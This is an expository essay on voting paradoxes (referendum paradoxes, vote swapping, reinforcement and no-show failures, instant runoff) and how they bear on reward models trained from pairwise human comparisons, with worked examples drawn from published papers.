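In this model, a district passes on only its order of preference, not the scores or margins behind it. Losing the margins can change the result of a Borda count. If the groups in the grouping where A won the head-to-head count calculate Borda totals instead, the two groups of ABC, CAB and BAC raters each give A 4 points, B 3 and C 2. The remaining group gives B 6, C 2 and A 1. Adding these totals would give the direct result, 12 points for B against 9 for A. But the groups pass on only the rankings ABC, ABC and BCA, and a Borda count of these gives A and B 4 points each. The rankings reduce B's five-point lead over A in one group to two points, the largest lead possible in a ranking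 of three options, while A's one-point leads in the other two groups stay the same.

A group's preference can contain a tie even if no rater declares one. In a group with the rankings ABC, CAB and CAB, the Borda totals are 4 for A, 4 for C and 1 for B, so the group's preference is a weak order with A and C tied at the top. A model that allowed only strict rankings would need an extra rule to separate them.

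Dindar and colleagues' first result is that a procedure satisfying a condition they call separability is exposed to the ordinary paradox if and only if it is exposed to the strong one. One direction is trivial, since a profile that goes wrong under every assignment goes wrong under at least one. The other direction is surprising. If a separable procedure has a profile that goes wrong under even one assignment, then the same procedure has some profile, perhaps a different one, that goes wrong under every assignment.

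"Exposed" describes a procedure here. An individual profile can show the ordinary paradox without the strong one, as the nine raters with three BAC rankings do. Some groupings of these raters elect A and others elect B, so the outcome depends on where the group boundaries are drawn. Under the strong paradox, the result differs from the direct count however the boundaries are drawn.

Many procedures based on a tournament solution are separable. A tournament solution is a rule that considers only which option wins each head-to-head contest, not the margin. Electing the option with the most wins is one example. If a separable procedure of this type produces the ordinary paradox in even one case, it is also subject to the strong paradox. A's victory over B among nine raters is such a case for any of these procedures that uses head-to-head majorities throughout and elects the Condorcet winner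 when there is one.

Scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking, need a separate argument because some procedures based on them are not separable. Dindar and colleagues prove that the strong paradox can occur under all scoring rules, including plurality and the Borda count. Borda is the rule that research most often finds underlying preference-based training. The result for Borda applies when each group of raters submits its own ranking of the responses, but not when all the comparisons are pooled.

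These theorems prove that for some profiles, no possible grouping gives the same result as the direct count. They do not establish how common such profiles are, and they could be very rare among real electorates or raters. Still, a developer who asks groups for rankings cannot assume that some choice of groups, by size, language or anything else, will make the result match the direct count.

Another weakness of Condorcet rules is that they violate reinforcement, which requires that if two electorates share some winners, they elect exactly those winners when merged. Reinforcement only applies to groups that already agree on a winner, so it doesn't cover the examples above, where the problem is how the groups' disagreement gets resolved.

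### Voters who exchange ballots across districts

If the outcome depends on who votes where, voters in different districts may gain by trading votes. Bervoets and Merlin, in *On Avoiding Vote Swapping*, describe an election with three candidates and three districts of ten voters each. It uses plurality rule at both levels, so the candidate with the most votes wins a district, and the candidate with the most districts wins the election.

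| Candidate | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

C wins every district. Suppose the supporters of A and B all like C least. The four A voters in district 1 are wasting their votes, so they agree to vote for B there. In return, two B voters in district 2 and two in district 3 vote for A.

| Candidate | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Total |
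|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

A now wins two districts and the election, although no candidate's total has changed. Voters have made such trades in real elections. Before the British general election of 2015, a website claimed to have arranged 21,410 swaps between Green and Labour supporters who wanted to keep the Conservatives out. A US appeals court has ruled that the constitution protects vote-swapping sites. Defenders argue that swaps correct the distortions of the district system, but Bervoets and Merlin are not convinced that they always do. In their example, C had the most votes before the trade. If C had ten votes in district 1 instead of six, the same trade would defeat a candidate chosen by a majority of all voters.

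A swap can benefit both voters only if there are at least three options. With two options, voters who agree have nothing to exchange, and any exchange between voters who disagree that changes the result leaves one of them worse off. When there is a third option, C, an A supporter and a B supporter can have different favourites but both want C to lose.

Head-to-head majorities offer some protection against this. Suppose C is the Condorcet winner of the two-stage count before two voters swap districts, and both voters prefer A to C. Their ballots both rank A above C, so the swap does not change the contest between A and C in any district. C still beats A, so A cannot become the Condorcet winner. The same argument holds for any number of such swaps. It fails only if there is a cycle among the districts before or after the swap, in which case the result depends on how the procedure handles cycles.

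Dindar and Lainé (2023) cover that harder case in *Vote swapping in irresolute two-tier voting procedures*. "Irresolute" procedures may elect several options at once, so Dindar and Lainé have to define when a voter prefers one set of winners to another. They use four definitions from the literature. Under one of these, Jerry Kelly's, a voter prefers one set to another only if nothing in the first is worse than anything in the second and something is better. A procedure is swap-proof under a given definition if no pairs of voters can become better off by exchanging their rankings. Dindar and Lainé identify which procedures based on simple majorities in both stages are swap-proof under each definition. They also find that no procedure based on scoring methods is swap-proof.

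Raters who work for different contractors are unlikely to conspire like this, but a manager who moves two raters between batches for scheduling reasons has the same effect as a vote swap. Bervoets and Merlin show that, as long as each district counts its ballots without regard to who cast them, immunity to swaps is equivalent to immunity to redrawing the districts at fixed sizes. This is because exchanging two voters' ballots has the same effect as moving each voter to the other's district, and a series of such exchanges can turn any division into any other with the same group sizes.

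Bervoets and Merlin use a stricter standard than Dindar and Lainé. They require that no swap change the result, whether or not anybody gains. They prove that no two-stage procedure can meet this standard together with two modest conditions. The first is that an option can win a district only if somebody there voted for it, and can win overall only if it won some district. The second is that no single voter can overturn an otherwise unanimous vote. The theorem holds for rankings as well as for single votes, even with only two options.

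In their simplest illustration, two districts of three voters use the same rule. One district votes AAA and the other BBB. Each elects its own favourite, so the final stage must break a tie, say in favour of A. Because swapping voters between districts must not change the result, A must win whenever the six voters split three to three, and also whenever the districts disagree.

A district that votes AAB cannot elect B. If it did, B would win overall when one district voted AAB and the other BBB. If an A voter in the first district swapped places with a B voter in the second, both districts would vote ABB. B would have to win again, so a district that votes ABB would also elect B. But then B would win overall when one district voted AAB and the other ABB, which is impossible because the voters are split three to three.

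So a district that votes AAB must elect A. In that case AAB and BBB together elect A. Swapping an A voter in the first district with a B voter in the second gives ABB and ABB, which together must also elect A. Hence one vote for A is enough to win a district, and one district is enough to win the election, so a single voter for A defeats five for B.

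## Why Condorcet rules are sensitive to merging, adding and removing voters

A two-stage count can go wrong when the groups disagree and a second vote has to decide the winner. Condorcet rules have a related weakness even when the groups agree. If two electorates each elect A under the same Condorcet rule, A can still lose when they pool their ballots and apply that rule again.

The economist Peyton Young introduced this principle, called reinforcement, in the 1970s. It also covers ties. If one electorate elects A alone and the other has a tie between A and B, the merged electorate should elect only A, the winner they share.

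### An eleven-voter merger

Suppose three of five voters rank the options ABC and the other two rank them BAC. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 5 to 0, so A is the Condorcet winner. Six more voters then join, of whom two rank the options ACB, two CBA and two BAC. Among these six, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 4 to 2. Each option has two first places, two second places and two last places, so the six voters as a group seem to favour no option.

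| Contest | First five | Next six | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 3–2 | B 4–2 | B 6–5 |
| B or C | B 5–0 | C 4–2 | B 7–4 |
| A or C | A 5–0 | A 4–2 | A 9–2 |

B is the Condorcet winner of the merged electorate, but A still wins under the Borda count. A leads B by 8 points to 7 among the first five voters, and the other six together give each option 6 points, so the final score is 14 to 13.

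This example proves that no Condorcet rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can satisfy reinforcement. In the six-voter block, renaming A as C, C as B and B as A produces the same six ballots. Such a rule therefore cannot elect one option without electing the other two, so all three must tie. The first five voters elect A alone, which makes A the only winner the two groups share, so reinforcement requires the merged electorate to elect A. But B is the merged electorate's Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet rule must elect B.

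Breaking the tie among the six voters does not avoid the problem. If the rule elects C there, applying the same renaming to the first five ballots turns them into three CAB and two ACB. C is then the Condorcet winner among the five, but A wins when the two groups are merged. The same method works if the rule elects B, so the proof also holds for rules without any symmetry.

If A is the Condorcet winner of both electorates, its margins over each rival are positive in both, and they stay positive when added together. A Condorcet rule can therefore violate reinforcement only if a cycle or a tie leaves at least one of the electorates without a Condorcet winner. That makes violations less likely in large public elections, where cycles seem to be uncommon. They are a greater concern in small groups, because Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found that cycles were much more common in smaller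 sets of voters.

### Whether a balanced block should cancel out

Some theorists think the merger reveals a fault in Condorcet's standard. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, splits any profile of three options into components that affect different voting rules. One component consists of balanced cycles, like the one the six voters form. It doesn't change an option's lead under any scoring rule, including Borda and plurality, but it does change the head-to-head margins. Saari argues that the votes in such a cycle should cancel to a complete tie.

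The cyclic component is the average of the margins taken in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). For the eleven voters, these margins are −1, +3 and −7, so the average is −5/3. Subtracting it from each margin leaves the part that Saari regards as meaningful.

| Margin | All eleven voters | Cyclic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | −5/3 | +2/3 |
| B over C | +3 | −5/3 | +14/3 |
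| C over A | −7 | −5/3 | −16/3 |

In the remainder, A leads B and B leads C, and these two leads add up to A's lead over C (2/3 + 14/3 = 16/3). Saari proves that the remainder always gives the Borda ranking, because the cyclic part raises one of each option's two margins by as much as it lowers the other. Any disagreement between the Borda ranking and the head-to-head results therefore comes from the cyclic part. Saari concludes that the Condorcet winner, which many theorists use as a standard for judging other rules, is itself suspect.

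Counting each pair separately also hides whether each voter's preferences are consistent. The six voters have consistent rankings, but their results, 4 to 2 in each contest, would be the same if four people each preferred A to C, C to B and B to A, and the other two held the opposite cycle.

Defenders of Condorcet rules answer that the block isn't neutral between A and B. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, describes a journal's anonymous reviewer using the same six ballots to object to Condorcet rules. Among 1,001 voters, A beats B by one vote, and both beat C by larger margins. When the six voters join them, B beats A by one vote. The reviewer found it ridiculous that a tied set of ballots could change the winner. Darlington replies that C is an obvious loser, so the choice is between A and B, and four of the six added voters prefer B.

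The disagreement is about what C's position shows about voters' preferences between A and B. The two ACB voters place C between A and B, so Borda gives A a two-point lead on each of their ballots. The four voters who prefer B rank it directly above A, giving it a one-point lead on each ballot. Borda therefore treats the two groups as cancelling out, which is justified only if voters who put C between A and B care twice as much about the difference as those who rank them next to each other. Rankings provide no evidence for or against that. If C withdrew, the same six voters would favour B by 4 to 2, and Borda would elect B by 6 to 5 among all eleven voters.

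Voters can also exploit Borda's reliance on positions. Four of the eleven voters rank BAC. If two of them falsely report BCA, A's total falls to 12 and B wins with 13. Saari's argument is therefore more persuasive when voters are sincere and nobody has chosen the list of options to influence the result.

### The smallest electorates that fail

Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that reinforcement conflicts with Condorcet rules, and a variant of their proof needs 13 voters. The eleven-voter example still works with nine voters. If one ABC voter and one BAC voter are removed from the first group, A still wins that group, beating B by 2 to 1, and B still wins the merged group, beating each rival by 5 to 4.

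In a June 2022 lecture, the economist Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters that makes the conflict unavoidable. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, found that it is eight for three options. They used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver showed that every Condorcet rule fails with eight voters, but the arguments they extracted from it involve hundreds or even thousands of profiles. For rules that treat all voters alike, they also give a proof that a person can follow.

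With seven voters or fewer, a rule can avoid the paradox if it chooses carefully among the winners under maximin (also called minimax), which elects the option with the smallest worst defeat. With three options, maximin gives the same result as several modern rules and as Condorcet's own proposal, which was to ignore the smallest majority when the majorities form a cycle.

A refinement of maximin always picks its winners from maximin's winners, but may break some ties. Brandt and colleagues constructed a refinement that satisfies reinforcement for up to seven voters. It breaks ties with an elaborate table of points that treats the options unequally, so its value lies in proving that the exact threshold is eight voters.

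For rules that treat options as well as voters alike, the limit falls to five voters, and the proof is short:

1. One voter ranks ABC and another ranks BAC. By symmetry, A and B either both win or both lose.
2. C cannot be a winner here. If it were, adding a CAB voter, who alone would elect C, would have to leave C as a winner. But A beats both rivals by 2 to 1 among those three voters. So A and B tie.
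3. Three other voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB. By symmetry, all three options tie.
4. Reinforcement requires the merged five voters to elect both A and B. But A beats B and C by 3 to 2 each, so a Condorcet rule must elect A alone.

In the same five ballots, A and B each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total and none can elect A alone. Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy reinforcement, provided that the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and that a large enough electorate always outweighs a small one. Under those conditions, any rule that elects A alone from these ballots violates reinforcement. Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries satisfy forms of reinforcement only because they return rankings or probabilities instead of a set of winners.

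### Voters who would do better to stay at home

Adding a single voter who votes sincerely can also make the outcome worse for that voter than if they had abstained. This is called the no-show paradox.

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. Under this rule, a voter can make their favourite lose by voting. Suppose four voters rank ABC, three BCA, two CAB and one BAC. A and C tie 5 to 5, so there is no Condorcet winner, and B wins the Borda count with 12 points to 11 for A and 7 for C. If a second BAC voter joins, A beats both B and C by 6 to 5 and wins as the Condorcet winner.

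Maximin avoids this. It already elects A in the ten-voter profile, because A has no defeats there, so the last voter loses nothing by voting. Moulin proved in 1988 that maximin with ties broken by a fixed order of the options never produces the no-show paradox when there are three options.

Conversely, Brandt and colleagues prove that among homogeneous Condorcet rules, only refinements of maximin can avoid the paradox. A rule is homogeneous if duplicating every ballot leaves the result unchanged. When several options tie, Brandt and colleagues judge the result by the voter's favorite among the winners.

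The earlier nine-voter cycle of four ABC, three BCA and two CAB voters, in which maximin elects A, illustrates the argument. Suppose another Condorcet rule elects C. If four CBA voters join one at a time, B then beats both A and C by 7 to 6. The rule must now elect B, so one of the newcomers must have made C, their favourite, lose by voting. If the rule instead elects B from the original nine voters, adding two BAC voters makes A the Condorcet winner, so one of them must have made B, their favourite, lose by voting. The argument does not apply to a rule that elects A, the maximin winner.

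Refining maximin is necessary but not sufficient. One version of Nanson's rule, which refines maximin, repeatedly removes every option with a below-average Borda score and recalculates the scores among the rest. It gives a three-way tie in the balanced six-voter block of ACB, CBA and BAC ballots. If a CAB voter joins, B's score falls below average and B is removed. A then beats C by 4 to 3, so the new voter, who ranks C first, has turned a tie that included C into a win for A alone.

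With four or more options, no Condorcet rule that always elects a single winner can avoid the paradox. Moulin's original proof used 25 voters. Later work reduced this to 12 and showed that no proof can use fewer.

Darlington (2016), in *Minimax is the best electoral system after all*, gives an example in which maximin itself fails. Sixteen voters rank four options: two ABDC, six BDCA, five CABD, one DABC and two DCAB. A's largest defeat is by 10 votes, B's by 4, C's by 6 and D's by 10, so B wins. Two more voters then join, both ranking the options ABCD. The largest defeats become 8, 6, 4 and 12, so C wins, although both new voters prefer B to C.

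The newcomers caused this by ranking A first and D last. Their ballots deepened B's worst defeat, which was against A, and reduced C's, which was against D. If only one of them had voted, B and C would have tied, with worst defeats of 5 votes each. However that tie was broken, one of the two newcomers would have done better by not voting.

Darlington considers the choice of C reasonable, given the newcomers' full ballots. He also argues that to gain by deliberately abstaining, voters would need to know almost exactly how everyone else will vote, including the cycles, and would probably harm themselves if they guessed wrong. This is a good reason not to fear manipulation, but it does not remove the harm, because the two ABCD voters get a worse result by voting sincerely whether or not they know it.

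### When opposite cycles cancel

Darlington also defends maximin against a four-option example of the reinforcement paradox. In one district of 18 voters, one ranks the options ABCD, six ADBC, five BCDA and six CDBA. In another of 25, eight rank them ABDC, two ADCB, nine CBDA and six DCBA. A wins under maximin in both districts, but C wins when they merge.

| Contest | 18 voters | 25 voters | All 43 |
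|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | B by 6 | C by 9 | C by 3 |
| C or D | C by 6 | D by 7 | D by 1 |
| D or B | D by 6 | B by 9 | B by 3 |
| A or any rival | Rival by 4 | Rival by 5 | Rival by 9 |
| Maximin winner | A | A | C |

In each district, B, C and D form a cycle with large margins, so A's defeats are the smallest. But the cycles run in opposite directions, so merging the districts largely cancels them, while A's defeats add up. After the merger, C's worst defeat is by one vote and A's is by 9.

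Darlington (2017), in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, calls the example contrived, but his main defence is that C is the better choice for the merged electorate. He concludes that maximin, more than other rules, requires analysing votes across the whole area the winner will serve. A strong cycle in one district may give a reason to reject the options in that cycle, but that reason can disappear in the larger electorate.

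The ballots partly support this defence. A is ranked last by 11 of the 18 voters in the first district and 15 of the 25 in the second, so its two victories look stranger than its defeat. Someone who dislikes electing an option that a majority ranks last will still object to maximin electing A in both districts.

The advice to count the whole electorate also assumes a definite electorate, such as the voters of a city choosing its mayor. A pool of raters may grow each month, so a developer who applies a Condorcet rule to each enlarged pool has no natural point at which to call the electorate complete.

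Darlington thinks simulations should decide between conflicting principles. In one study he simulated 100,000 elections, each with ten candidates and 100 voters placed at random on two policy dimensions, and assumed that voters prefer candidates close to themselves. When maximin and Borda chose different winners, maximin's was closer to the average voter more than half the time. This is evidence that a rule can violate reinforcement and still find central candidates. It is weaker evidence against reinforcement, because the study measured centrality rather than consistency across electorates, and Darlington acknowledges that Borda did better than maximin under one other voting model.

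### Instant runoff fails for a different reason

Some rules that aren't Condorcet rules also violate reinforcement, such as instant runoff. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until someone has a majority. It can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as it did in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont.

*Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) examines how susceptible three-candidate elections are to the paradox. An election counts as susceptible if its ballots can be divided into two parts that both elect the same candidate, even though that candidate loses the full election. One real case is the 2022 election for Alaska's Senate District E. Cathy Giessel received 5,653 first-place votes, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. Cacy was eliminated, and Giessel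 beat Holland by 7,883 to 5,953.

McCune and Wilson divide these ballots so that Holland wins both parts. In the smaller part, with 1,614 ballots, Cacy drops out first and Holland beats Giessel by 737 to 735. In the larger part, Giessel has the fewest first places (5,029, against 5,031 for Holland and 5,035 for Cacy), so she drops out first and Holland then beats Cacy. Cacy wins both parts under another division. This happens without a cycle. Giessel beats both rivals head-to-head in the larger part, so a Condorcet rule would have elected her there.

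A candidate with a majority of first places is safe from this, because they must have a majority in at least one part of any division. Close three-way races are more susceptible. If every possible distribution of complete rankings is equally likely, about 24.9% of large elections are susceptible, as are 56.8% of those without a first-place majority. In a model where voters and candidates lie along a single political dimension, the overall figure is 16.6%. McCune and Wilson also analysed a large collection of real elections from the United States and Scotland, and their overall conclusion is that instant runoff is highly susceptible when there are three candidates.

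McCune and Wilson count an election as "susceptible" if any division of its voters would produce the paradox, and they recognise that the harm to the losing candidate may be highly theoretical. Holland's two victories depend on margins of two votes at crucial points. The model percentages therefore measure how often a suitable division exists, which could be far more often than two actual districts would produce the paradox.

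Because of this paradox, election officials cannot find the instant-runoff winner from the winners in each precinct, so they must collect the number of ballots with each ranking. For a scoring rule, they need only each precinct's point totals. For maximin, they need only the head-to-head margins, which also add up across precincts, even though an option can win every precinct under maximin and lose overall.

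## What a reward model does with disagreeing raters

When a developer pools all the raters' comparisons and fits one reward model, the reversals of a two-stage count cannot occur because there are no separate group results to combine. But the fit still has to turn conflicting comparisons into a single order of the options. When raters compare every pair equally often, that order matches the Borda count.

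### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Suppose raters compare A with another option X n(A,X) times, and A wins w(A,X) of those comparisons. At the maximum-likelihood scores, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(A) is zero, which gives

sum over X of [n(A,X) × σ(r(A) − r(X))] = sum over X of w(A,X)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually won. The same equation holds for every option. The best fit therefore matches each option's total wins exactly but can be wrong about individual pairs.

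If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by total wins, which is the Borda order. Suppose the fit gives A a higher score than B. The model then predicts that A will beat any third option more often than B does, and will win more than half of the comparisons between the two, so A's predicted total is higher than B's. Since predicted and observed totals match, A must have won more comparisons than B. By the same reasoning, options with equal scores must have equal totals.

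*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result for any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The theorem assumes a finite list of options, unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each option that can take any value. With unlimited comparisons, the observed wins reflect the whole population of raters. In a smaller dataset with equal numbers of comparisons, the scores still follow the Borda order of the wins in that dataset.

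The theorem also holds with a penalty on large scores. Without one, an option that won every comparison would have no best score, because raising its score would always improve the fit. The penalty adds a term to the left side of the equation that rises with the option's score, so the argument still works.

A neural network cannot choose every score freely, so Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a synthetic test. Their options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone, while one above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the other half. Each option's average value therefore equals its number, but the share of comparisons it wins drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at the 0.8 mark, where the raters begin to disagree. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average values.

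### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this overrides a majority. Five people compare red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two rank them RGB and three rank them BRG, the same pattern as in the five-voter example that introduced the Borda count. If each person judges each pair once, the number of wins for each colour equals its Borda total in that example: 7 for R, 6 for B and 2 for G. The fit therefore puts R first, although three of the five people put B first.

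Solving the likelihood equations with G's score at zero gives R about 1.55 and B about 1.24. These scores imply the following percentages.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| R over B | 40% | 58% |
| R over G | 100% | 82% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |

R's two percentages add up to 140 in both columns, as the likelihood equation requires. The totals match because the fit understates R's lead over G and overstates R's support against B, so it predicts the wrong winner between R and B. It predicts that 58% of people prefer R to B, when 60% prefer B to R.

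Without comparisons involving G, the fit would put B ahead of R by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With them, R leads by 0.31, even though no one has changed their mind about R and B and no one puts G first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe this as a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. In reward modelling, the irrelevant option may be another response that a language model generated.

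A small lead in the scores can have a large effect on the trained model. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the starting model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting odds of R against B by exp((r(R) − r(B))/β). With β = 0.1, R's lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds by about 21. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would choose R in about 95% of the cases where it gave one of them.

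### Whether the Borda order is a mistake

One argument for R is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank B last. A model that gives everyone the same answer may do well to compromise, but whether R is the better compromise depends on how strongly people feel about the options, which their comparisons do not record.

An example by Siththaranjan and colleagues is harder to defend, because they specify the values as well as the rankings. For ten raters, it looks like this:

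| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 | ABC |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | BCA |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | CBA |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | |

B wins 13 comparisons and A wins 12, so the fitted reward model ranks B first. But A has the highest average value by a wide margin, and six of the ten raters rank A first. Either following the majority or maximising average value would therefore mean choosing A.

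The two standards can also conflict. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader who value summary lengths differently. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones, but medium wins the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. Medium also wins a narrow majority of comparisons against each rival, so majority rule would choose it too.

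Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward model does rank options by average value if raters' departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. Such disagreement resembles random noise. The guarantee fails when some options divide raters more than others, as A does in the table. Reward models are therefore more likely to depart from average value on contested questions than on questions where raters differ only in small, unsystematic ways.

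Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under any Borda count. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing in reward modelling than in elections, because there are so many options and the outcome is a set of scores rather than a single winner.

The Borda order comes from the fitting method, and the data do not require it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the pairwise percentages also contain enough information to apply maximin, which would elect B in the colour example.

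### How the choice of pairs changes the order

Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often. The likelihood equation still holds, but an option's total wins now depend on how often it appears and which opponents it faces. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that the fit minimises the average error across pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. The error for each pair is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the fitted percentage predicts the actual one.

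If some set of scores reproduces every percentage, the model can fit them all without error and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong. In the colour example, R and B tie when people compare them with each other exactly twice as often as they compare either one with G. If they compare R and B more often than that, B comes first, even though the five people's preferences haven't changed.

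Leaving out a pair altogether has a larger effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers three types of rater, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If the types are equally common, this is the three-voter cycle, in which every majority is two to one. The fitted order then depends on which pairs the dataset includes.

| Pairs compared equally often | Fitted order |
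|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | ABC |
| B with C, C with A | BCA |
| C with A, A with B | CAB |
| All three pairs | Three-way tie |

In the first case, A's score is ln 2 higher than B's, and B's is ln 2 higher than C's. Each gap corresponds to two-to-one odds, which multiply to four to one, so the model predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, although only a third do. Pásztor and colleagues write that all annotators prefer A to B and B to C, but in their example only majorities do, which is enough to produce this result. A developer who saw only the comparisons of A with B and B with C would see no sign of a cycle, because the scores fit both perfectly.

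Developers often sample the responses to be compared from a language model. Shirali and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The frequency of a pair is then proportional to the product of the two responses' frequencies, so every term in the likelihood equation for A contains A's own frequency, which cancels out. This leaves a weighted Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers A to a response drawn from that distribution. They prove the result for DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, and note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF.

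Their numerical example has two equally common types of rater and three responses:

| Response | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each rater's choices among three responses, A, B and C, follow the Bradley-Terry model. When C makes up 2% of the samples and A and B are equally common, the reward model ranks B highest. When C makes up 4%, it ranks A highest. Raters choose B over A only 50.2% of the time, but they choose A over C 57% of the time and B over C only 52%. A few more comparisons with C are therefore enough to outweigh B's lead over A. The ranking reverses at such a low frequency of C because A and B are nearly tied, so it should be less sensitive to sampling when preferences are clear.

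Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each answer, then calculated the Borda counts. When all four answers were sampled equally often, the third answer won, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the winner. This is indirect evidence about reward models, since each respondent gave only one answer and the researchers derived the comparisons from a model of choice.

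The sampling distribution can also shift during a project. As a policy improves, it generates different responses, and developers may collect new comparisons from them. The reward model's ranking of two old responses can then change because the responses they are typically compared with have changed, even if raters' preferences stay the same.

### When both groups agree and the fit does not

So far, the same mix of raters has judged every pair. Dai and Fleisig observe that nothing guarantees which raters judge which responses. Uneven assignment can reverse a preference that every group of raters shares.

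Suppose two groups have these preferences:

| | Prefer A to C | Prefer B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 20% |

With C's score fixed at zero, a Bradley-Terry fit to group 1 alone gives A a score of 2.20 and B a score of 1.39. A fit to group 2 alone gives A −0.85 and B −1.39. Both groups therefore place A above B, but group 1 places C last and group 2 places it first.

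The developer collects 100 comparisons of A with C and 100 of B with C, but none of A with B. Group 1 makes 10 of the A–C comparisons and 90 of the B–C comparisons. Group 2 makes the rest.

| | A's wins over C | B's wins over C |
|---|---|---|
| From group 1 | 9 of 10 | 72 of 90 |
| From group 2 | 27 of 90 | 2 of 10 |
| Pooled | 36 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The pooled fit gives A a score of ln(36/64), or −0.58, and B a score of ln(74/26), or 1.05. B is now well ahead, and the model predicts that 83% of raters would choose B over A.

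Group 1 dislikes C, so almost any option beats C there. This group made most of the judgements of B, while the group that likes C made most of the judgements of A. A difference between the groups therefore appears in the fit as a difference between A and B. If each group had made half of each kind of comparison, A would have beaten C 60% of the time, B would have beaten C 50% of the time, and A would have come first.

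This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups' data are combined. It can happen even though no group takes a majority decision and the pooled count includes every comparison. In a referendum paradox, we can judge the grouped result against the direct count, but here the pooled data are misleading, and the groups' shared preference shows up only when their data are kept separate.

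Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) study this family of fits more generally in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. They find that maximum-likelihood fits do not always follow the majority and fail other consistency conditions from social choice theory. One condition they examine, separability, resembles reinforcement. It requires that if two datasets each give A a higher score than B, the combined data do so too. The fit violates this condition on the two groups above. Dindar and colleagues use "separability" for a different condition.

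Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement when voters submit complete rankings, so uneven coverage causes the problem here. Suppose each group's choices follow its own Bradley-Terry scores, the same mix of groups judges every pair, and raters compare all pairs equally often. If every group scores A above B, then in every group A wins more often than B against each opponent. Averaging over the groups preserves that advantage, so the pooled fit must also score A above B.

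Comparing A directly with B would help. The groups' own scores imply that 69% of group 1 and 63% of group 2 would choose A over B. If the developer added such comparisons, half from each group, the pooled fit would still rank B first until there were about 118 of them, and would then rank A first.

A developer who knows the raters' groups can detect the problem by fitting rewards separately for each group. Without that information, the developer would see nothing unusual in the pooled percentages of 36 and 74. The scores reproduce both exactly, so checking how well the model fits the data would not reveal the problem.

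Sometimes the prompt indicates which group of raters judged the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this in an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two sets contained different kinds of prompt, so a model could learn to apply the right criterion to each. To study the effect of mixing the criteria, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

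They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness. By the same logic, raters who judge responses in different languages may cause less confusion than raters who apply different standards to the same kinds of prompt.

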